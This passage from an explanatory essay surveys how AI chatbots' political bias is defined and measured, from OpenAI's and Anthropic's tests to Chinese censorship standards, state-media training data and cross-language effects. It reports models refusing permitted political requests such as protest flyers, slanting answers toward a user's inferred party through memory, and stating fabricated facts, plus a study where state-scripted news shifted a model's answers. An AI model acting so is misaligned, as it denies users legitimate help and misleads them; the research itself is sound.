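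The objection is much stronger against the government's power to judge neutrality than against the aim of neutrality. Officials who identify bias under these contracts answer to a president from one party, and the other party has no say, whereas even a parliament with a large government majority has opposition members. A later president could keep every sentence of the order but replace DEI with a doctrine popular on the right, and have the agencies test for that. Removing DEI from the guidance and from GSA's terms reduces the problem on paper, but the order still mentions DEI. A published test, run by a body that both parties appoint, would answer much of the objection. GSA's clause does the opposite by letting the government assess models for "other factors determined by the Government".

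### OpenAI's test: five slants on each topic

Companies also had their own reasons to measure political bias, and two published tests within four months of the order. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five questions range from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative question begins with the claim that the country is "being invaded".

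GPT-5 Thinking then scored the answers for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's view, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- amplifying the slant of the question
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to answer without a good reason

A score of 0 means no bias and 1 means very strong bias. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, while charged questions produced a moderate amount.

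Charged liberal questions skewed the answers more than charged conservative ones did. The cause could be the models or the questions, because the two versions differ in more than their political slant. On the border, the liberal question accuses the government of racism and mentions dying children, while the conservative one proposes using the military. If the liberal question is more provocative, it would skew even a perfectly balanced model's answers more.

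OpenAI also applied the test to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of bias. That is a share of all answers, including those about recipes and computer code. If one answer in 100 were political, almost 1% of the political answers could show signs of bias and the overall share would still be below 0.01%.

The score measures distance from OpenAI's own rules. The company wrote the definition and the reference answers that illustrate it, and used its own model for the grading. Even the reference answers did not score 0.

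### Anthropic's test: the same request from both sides

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) uses pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policy and one for an essay defending the Republicans'. The company wrote 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task, from essays to jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the two answers in each pair. If one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other got bullet points, the pair scored low for even-handedness.

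Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic regards the first four as about equal. The test also recorded how often answers acknowledged the opposing view. Among the models with published figures, the rate ranged from 46% for Opus 4.1 to 31% for Llama 4. Llama 4 refused most often, in 9% of cases, and Grok 4 almost never refused.

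Claude Sonnet 4.5 was therefore grading its own answers as well as its rivals', although it scored two rivals above itself. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same answers, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. High agreement shows that the scoring is consistent, but both models could overlook the same problems. Comparing Claude's score with GPT-5's is also less fair than it looks, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their companies' standing instructions, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Claude's instructions included directions to be even-handed.

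Grok scored 96% on paired requests, meaning that it helped both sides about equally when the request named a side. In Sweden, its texts were more conservative than those of five other models when the requests named no side. The Energy Department's clause concerns what a model does by default, so a high score on paired requests is weak evidence that a model complies. OpenAI's neutral questions come closer to measuring default behavior.

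Comparing pairs also suits a country with two large parties. In a parliament with seven parties, each topic has 21 possible pairs, so Anthropic's 1,350 comparisons would become 28,350. Even in the United States, the method leaves out a libertarian who wants lower taxes and open borders.

The companies have since replaced all of these models, so the scores apply only to those available in late 2025. Both tests can still be used, and Anthropic has published its requests and grading instructions so that others can run its test.

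### Approval from each side

OpenAI and Anthropic use models to judge whether an answer is fair, whereas Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, would ask the people whose views are at stake. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side of a controversial question should agree that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve. Nobody has to agree with the whole answer, since it will include the other side's view.

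Stray rejects the idea that a neutral model never changes anybody's mind. If developers trained a model by penalising every shift in users' voting intentions, it would learn to hide good arguments, or even to lie, whenever the truth might persuade somebody. In an experiment by Potter and colleagues, conversations with several models made people slightly more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. Stray argues that this shift alone doesn't prove bias, because it could have come from sound arguments rather than missing information.

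Suppose a chatbot has two possible answers about an inheritance tax, and a survey finds how many people on each side think their view got a fair hearing:

| | Supporters of the tax | Opponents | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Answer 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If the sides are equally large, Answer 1 has the higher average, 65% against 60%. If supporters make up 70% of the public, the averages are 71% and 60%. Stray's rule selects Answer 2 in both cases. Answer 2 scores 20 points lower than Answer 1 among supporters and only 10 points higher among opponents, but the rule prevents the larger side from improving its own treatment at the smaller side's expense.

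Exact equality would be a mistake, however. If a third answer had 70% approval on one side and 65% on the other, both sides would prefer it to Answer 2, although their percentages differ. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at the same time, which handles this case better. In symbols, if *a*ᵢ(*y*) is the share of side *i* that finds answer *y* fair, the chatbot should give the answer with the largest value of

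min(*a*₁(*y*), *a*₂(*y*), …, *a*ₙ(*y*))

The third answer scores 65 by this formula and Answer 2 scores 60.

Some evidence suggests that people with opposing politics can recognise the same slant. Harrison (2025) reports on a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in models' answers on contentious topics. Instructions could move many of the models to a more neutral stance, which more users trusted.

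### The same rule with seven parties

With seven parties, the least satisfied one determines the result. For example, 75% of the supporters of six parties might approve of Answer X, but only 40% of the seventh party's supporters might, while 45% of each party's supporters approve of Answer Y. The formula would select Y. If the seventh party has 5% of the voters, choosing Y over X lowers overall approval from about 73% to 45%. Most people would find the selected answer unfair, and approval would rise by only five points among the seventh party's supporters.

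Leaders of a small party could exploit this by telling supporters to reject any answer that doesn't favour the party or that corrects one of its false claims. The model's answers would then have to change. This can also happen with two sides, but each additional party adds a potential veto.

Measurement also becomes harder with more parties. For each answer to each question, a survey needs about 385 people per party to estimate approval within five percentage points. That is 770 people for two parties and almost 2,700 for seven. Small samples also distort the result. Suppose true approval is 60% in every party and the survey asks 100 supporters of each. Chance will put some parties above 60% and others below, so the lowest figure will average about 57% with two parties and 53% with seven. The developer would then keep rewriting the answer to please whichever party came last by chance.

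One advantage of Stray's rule in a parliament with many parties is that a party gains no room by splitting in two. The lowest figure stays the same as long as both halves judge the answer as the old party did. A developer could also reduce the number of sides by grouping parties that agree on the question, since seven parties might take only three positions on inheritance tax. But somebody has to decide which parties belong together, and a party that wants the tax for its own reasons may not accept another party's arguments as its own.

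Even the better answer in the two-sided example left 40% of each camp dissatisfied. This is consistent with Fisher and colleagues' argument that complete neutrality is impossible. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they hold that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they describe eight ways to approximate it. Some apply to a single answer, such as refusing, setting out several reasonable views or admitting a bias. Others apply to a whole AI system, and one applies to the market, where several models with different leanings may balance one another.

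The two proposals fit together fairly well, because Fisher and colleagues offer a choice of methods, each with drawbacks, and Stray offers a way to compare the results. Researchers could ask people on each side whether they would prefer a refusal, an overview or an answer with a declared slant. The most popular choice may differ between a question about abortion and one about road tolls.

### Balanced answers from a model that still knows the parties

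Surveys and the companies' tests measure only what a model writes. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, June 2026) examined what happens inside a model, comparing the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 before and after alignment.

The comparison relies on a simple classifier that learned to tell Republicans from Democrats using the aligned model's internal activity as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The classifier places each text on a line, with Republican texts towards one end and Democratic texts towards the other. Given one tweet from each party, it puts them in the right order about 93.5% of the time.

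Tam then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences and recorded where each fell on that line. The unaligned model often took a side, though not always the same one. It wrote that Medicare for All, a plan for public health insurance, would "be a disaster for the American people", and that Trump's presidency was a disaster for the environment. The aligned model described the plan neutrally and listed key aspects of the presidency. Its positions on the line spanned less than a quarter of the unaligned model's range.

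A second program broke the internal activity down into 32,768 components. Tam identified five that corresponded to partisan talking points, such as attacks on Biden or progressive appeals on abortion and guns. These were sometimes active in the unaligned model, but all five stayed at zero in the aligned model for all 84 sentences. Tam then strengthened individual components while the models wrote. With the anti-Biden component turned up, the unaligned model called federal DEI programmes "a joke", while the aligned one still described what the programmes were for.

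Tam concludes that alignment cut the connection between the partisan structure and the text but left the structure in place. Earlier work supports the claim that the structure remained. When researchers steered the aligned model along the whole party axis instead of one component, some of its answers switched political sides.

The aligned model's answers were balanced on every political sentence. Its internal positions leaned slightly Republican, but this doesn't mean that the model has a hidden party bias. Tam traces most of the lean to a constant that comes from the collection of tweets, and part of the rest to a formal style with numbered points, which was more common in the Republican tweets. An auditor who looked only at the internal positions would have suspected a right-wing bias that didn't appear in the answers.

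A model needs some internal distinction between Democrats and Republicans to explain what either party wants. Both the parliamentary proposal and a neutral overview depend on this knowledge, so the remaining structure is not necessarily a fault.

The result suggests that a model's neutral answers under test conditions may not stay neutral when conditions change. Ordinary users can't alter a model's internal activity, but they can tell it who they are. Tam warns that a model that infers a user's party from a long conversation may start to slant its answers. The study did not test this. It covers only one small model from 2024, so the mechanism may differ in other models.

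*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project, tested ChatGPT on real users' accounts a few months later. The researchers recruited 160 users in five states in the last days before the midterm elections of November 2026. Each account received the same questions twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two models from different companies, which were not told which answers had used memory, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans).

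With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the scale. The difference seemed to be in what the answers emphasised, since their sources and tone hardly changed. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright, and both used memory.

An average shift this small would be hard for any one user to notice, but some answers moved much further. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a balanced answer without memory and a recommendation of the Democratic candidate with it. Memory can also remove a slant, as it did for a Republican in Ohio whose answer was rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. The analysis is preliminary, and it can't show whether ChatGPT works internally as Tam describes. But it shows that tests on blank accounts, including both companies'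 tests, don't measure how memory changes the answers people read.

### Models that lean openly

If neutrality is so hard to define and maintain, a developer can openly declare a leaning instead, which is the third option Stammbach and colleagues listed. Newspapers in many countries have long done this. A reader who knows that a newspaper is conservative can allow for its slant and also buy another. With declared leanings, no official has to decide what neutral means, and a view that a shared neutral answer would cover in half a sentence gets a full defence.

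Grok is the closest existing example, but an imperfect one. Elon Musk wants a model closer to his own views, but his company, xAI, advertises Grok as truth-seeking rather than conservative. Users know about its leaning mainly from news reports and tests, and the two German tests of xAI's chatbots pointed to different parties.

In October 2026, Spektrum's *US-Zwischenwahlen* reported an experiment on the American midterms that found a clearer division, with OpenAI's GPT on the Democrats' side and Grok on the Republicans'. The slant came from the choice of sources and subjects, which makes it difficult to detect in a single conversation. Suppose two users ask different models how the economy has done under the president. One model writes about employment and cites the White House, and the other writes about prices and cites a consumer group. Every sentence in both answers could be true, and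 neither user would see what the other model had selected.

The result also gives reason to doubt that models with different political leanings will balance one another. They do so only for people who use more than one model. Most people choose a newspaper at least partly for its politics, but they may choose a chatbot because it writes good code, costs less or came with their phone, and get its political leaning as well. A market also represents the views of those who can afford to build a popular model. The Swiss work shows that a university team can train a small model to express the views of many parties, but a small party would still struggle to attract users to its own chatbot.

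A declaration of a model's political leaning would help most if it appeared next to the answer and someone outside the company had checked it. Under the executive order's exception, a developer's political judgments only have to be "readily accessible" to the user, so a page in a long technical document might be enough.

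## Parliaments without opposition, and models used abroad

The American order influences models through what the government buys, whereas China's government decides which chatbots companies may offer the public. China's legislature, the National People's Congress, has almost 3,000 members. Eight small parties hold seats alongside the Communist Party, but all accept its leadership, so there is no opposition. If every model took its political views from the parliament of the country it serves, Chinese models would take theirs from the National People's Congress.

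### What the Chinese rules demand

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. They require chatbots and similar services to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, and democracy and freedom as the Communist Party understands them. They forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

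The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that came into force the same month, describes how to test a model. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it. Testers sample from three question banks, which need updating at least once a month.

| Test | Questions in the bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | 90% of answers show none of 31 listed risks |
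| Questions to refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | The model refuses at most 5% |

Under the last test, a model cannot comply simply by refusing everything political. The questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a model has to discuss the political system while avoiding the listed risks, eight of which concern core socialist values. The standard also excludes any source of training text in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The standard's translators at Georgetown University say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

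### How Chinese models answer

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually in 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. Most of the questions concerned events or people that the government is known to censor, so we can infer little about everyday use from these rates. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply worse or more cautious in general.

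DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons technology. With a refusal, users at least know that something is missing, but someone who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to doubt this answer.

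Pan and Xu can't show that the rules caused the refusals. ChatGLM, which refused least, is the only one of the four models released before the rules took effect. But it was also developed at a university, which could also explain its fewer refusals, and one model is weak evidence.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models identical political requests set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. Refusals also depended more on whether a request would help people organise than on whether it criticised the government, and the models even resisted helping with peaceful rallies in support of the government. Aligning a model to parliamentary views would not produce this pattern, because support for the government is the one position certain to be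 represented in the National People's Congress. The Chinese restrictions partly limit what citizens may do together, so they permit less than the parliamentary standard would, even in China.

### Which parliaments count?

A model can follow a parliamentary rule correctly and still express almost only one view if the parliament has no opposition. In 2018 China's National People's Congress abolished the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to 2, with three abstentions. A model that gave each view in proportion to these votes would oppose the change about once in 1,500 replies.

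The standard could be limited to parliaments whose members face real competition, since elected parties get their authority from voters who can remove them. Someone would then have to decide which parliaments qualify, and the parliamentary standard was meant to spare companies such decisions. China's government, for example, calls its own system a "whole-process people's democracy", and a company that rejects this description is taking a side in a political dispute.

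The dilemma is less severe if the parliament's views are only the minimum a model should represent. A model can state the Communist Party's position on presidential terms accurately, explain that the authorities jail people who start opposition parties, and add what critics in exile say. None of this requires deciding whether the Congress is a real parliament. But someone has to choose which critics to include, and that choice matters more when the parliament contains fewer views.

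A developer who still wants to set conditions could require free elections, a legal opposition and a free press. These are easy to apply to Switzerland, which meets all three, and to China, which meets none, but harder to apply to Turkey.

| Condition | In Turkey's favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Free elections | The president needed a run-off in 2023; the largest opposition party, the CHP, won the most votes in the 2024 local elections | In March 2025 the authorities jailed the mayor of Istanbul, the president's main rival |
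| Legal opposition | Parties outside the president's alliance won 277 of 600 seats in 2023 | Prosecutors tried to have the main pro-Kurdish party banned, and its candidates ran under another party's name |
| Free press | Opposition newspapers and broadcasters exist | Insulting the president is a crime, and owners close to the government control most large media |

Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political freedom, classes Turkey as "not free". A developer that used this rating as a cutoff would exclude the Turkish parliament, including the opposition members who hold 277 seats and whom the rule was meant to protect. If the developer required only a legal opposition, Turkey would qualify, and a model might present its parliament as a fair picture of the country's politics while a leading candidate was in prison.

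It would be better to use the conditions to decide what a model adds. The model would always state the positions of parties with seats. If the authorities have barred a party or candidate, it would include their positions too, and where the press isn't free, it would check claims against foreign sources. If Turkey were misjudged, the user would then miss a paragraph rather than the positions of every party in its parliament.

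A rule for excluding parties that is sensible in one democracy can fail elsewhere. In Germany, a developer can reasonably leave the decision to the constitutional court. In Thailand, the constitutional court dissolved the Move Forward party in August 2024 because it had campaigned to change the law against insulting the monarchy. The party had won the most seats a year earlier, so a model that dropped every party banned by a court would have dropped the one with the most voters. Deferring to a court makes sense only if the court is independent, and somebody has to judge whether it is. A developer could rely on several published ratings instead of one, partly because Freedom House, which publishes one of them, has long received much of its money from the American government.

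### Restrictions that reach other countries

Models also carry political views and restrictions across borders without anyone adopting a rule. In an early study, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, posted in October 2024, Buyl and colleagues had models describe well-known political figures in English and Chinese and measured how favourable the descriptions were. The results varied with the model's region of origin and the language of the request. A version published in 2026 extended the comparison to all six official languages of the United Nations. The title overstates what the method can show, because companies in different regions train on different text as well as make different decisions, and either could explain the results.

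A government can influence the model of a company it doesn't regulate just by filling the web with free articles. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a large open training collection for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Overall, 1.64% of the documents shared long passages with such articles, as did 24% of the documents that mentioned certain leaders or institutions. The team then gave extra training on scripted news to a model from Meta's Llama family. Meta doesn't answer to the Chinese regulator, but after 6,400 articles the retrained model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original's almost 80% of the time.

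In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* Many readers took the study to show that chatbots criticise Western leaders more readily than authoritarian ones. Researchers asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten countries. Five of the countries enforce laws against such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States). The table gives the share of requests refused.

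| Model | Countries without enforced laws against criticism | Countries with them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| **All ten models** | **14%** | **34%** |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a flyer against Donald Trump in all five attempts and against Xi Jinping in none. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the king of Thailand on the grounds that this would violate Thai law, although the request came from Australia. Models from American companies show much the same gap as DeepSeek's in which leaders they will criticise, so a developer's home country alone does not explain it. Developers can avoid this gap, as Grok and GPT-5.2 show.

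The Board doesn't know the cause. The models may have learned from text that presents criticising some rulers as dangerous, or training meant to keep users safe may have made them more likely to refuse requests about protests in countries where protesters go to prison. Local law can't fully explain the refusals, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, which has free elections and a strong opposition, and only 7.5% of those about the other four countries in its group.

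Answers that gave an opinion were less likely to state that people should support the repressive governments. But they were also less likely to state that there were good reasons to protest, often because of the danger. The study used only English and tested the models through developers' interfaces, so people using the companies' apps may get different results.

How widely a restriction applies depends partly on where the developer puts it. A filter in a company's chat service affects only that service, while a restriction trained into the model is in every copy, including those that foreign companies download and build on. Liu, Yu and colleagues found the China gap in models that anyone can download, although their experiments couldn't separate the effects of service filters from those of training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Naseh and colleagues in which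 DeepSeek's R1 showed signs of censorship in several languages and passed them on to smaller models trained on its answers.

### Opinions trained in English appear in German

A developer may not be able to keep each country's politics inside its own language, with French party positions in French and Italian ones in Italian. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2026) first asked 15 models, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, to agree or disagree with the 239 policy statements that Ceron and colleagues used. Six models answered consistently enough to analyse. Their overall leaning did not differ significantly between languages, even though public opinion differs between the countries where people speak them. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than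 in English.

Similar answers in five languages could be a coincidence, so the team trained the models to answer differently in one language and checked whether their answers changed in the others. They took 10,000 statements from party manifestos written in English, half left-wing and half right-wing, and turned them into 20,000 training examples. They then trained two small models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1, using direct preference optimisation. For a left-wing version, the preferred reply agreed with left-wing statements and disagreed with right-wing ones. For a right-wing version, they swapped the preferred and rejected replies.

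The training moved the models' opinions by about the same amount in all five languages. The only statistically significant difference between languages was in the right-wing Llama's views on the welfare state. The shift to the right was larger than the shift to the left, probably because the models had started on the left. When the team asked for written summaries instead of agreement, the left-wing versions leaned left the most and the right-wing versions the least, but nearly all still leaned left.

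A developer might train a chatbot for Austria on German text to match the Austrian parliament's political leaning. If the result holds more widely, the chatbot's answers to users in France and Spain will partly share that leaning. Training the same model for a second country might then undo some of the training for the first. The Swiss model might avoid this problem because its template labels each opinion with a party's name. Weeber and colleagues trained a general leaning without labels, and nobody has repeated their test with a model that represents several parties. The labels would also need to include the country, since "the Greens" or "the Social Democrats" could mean parties in a dozen parliaments.

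The experiment covered two small models and five Western languages that share an alphabet. Opinions may carry over less between languages that have less in common. In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, training on Chinese news affected answers in Japanese more than answers in Korean, which shares fewer characters with Chinese.

### Location, language or request

A chatbot that serves many countries needs some way to decide whose parties to describe. It could go by where the user is, which language the user writes in, or which country the question is about. These methods often disagree:

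| User and question | By location | By language | By request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A German in Zurich asks in German about German pensions | Swiss parties | German, Austrian or Swiss parties | German parties |
| A Turkish speaker in Berlin asks in Turkish about rents in Berlin | German parties | Turkish parties | German parties |
| A Mexican in Madrid asks in Spanish about "the abortion law" | Spanish parties | Parties in about 20 countries | Unclear |
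| A student in Shanghai asks in Chinese about Taiwan's defence budget | The Communist Party | Parties in China, Taiwan or Singapore | Taiwanese parties |

Language is the weakest guide. Weeber and colleagues' results suggest that writing in French does not bring out French opinion, so relying on language gains a developer little where the press is free and can do harm where it isn't. Waight and colleagues compared models' answers about 37 governments in English and in the local language, choosing languages with at least 70% of their speakers in one country. The less free a country's media, the more the local-language answers tended to favour its government. They ran these tests in 2023 and 2024, but Messing, one of the researchers, reports that newer models reproduce phrases from Chinese state media at higher rates than the older ones.

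Choosing a parliament by the user's location works for questions such as "who should I vote for?", where the user probably means the next election nearby. But it ignores emigrants' interest in the country they left and gives people in repressive countries the narrowest range of views.

The request is the best guide when it names or clearly implies a country. Anyone who asks about German pensions, wherever they live, wants to know what German parties propose. When the request is unclear, as with the Mexican in Madrid, the chatbot can ask, or assume Spain and say so in the first sentence. This also works for people with ties to two countries, who can ask about each in turn.

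A company that offers a chatbot in China still has to follow Chinese rules or leave the market. But it can apply the restriction in its Chinese service instead of building it into the model, much as social media companies block a post in one country and leave it visible elsewhere. The Oversight Board also wants companies to tell users when a law has affected an answer and to name the country. The student in Shanghai might not get that notice, but a user in Nairobi who asks the same question should get the Taiwanese parties' positions.
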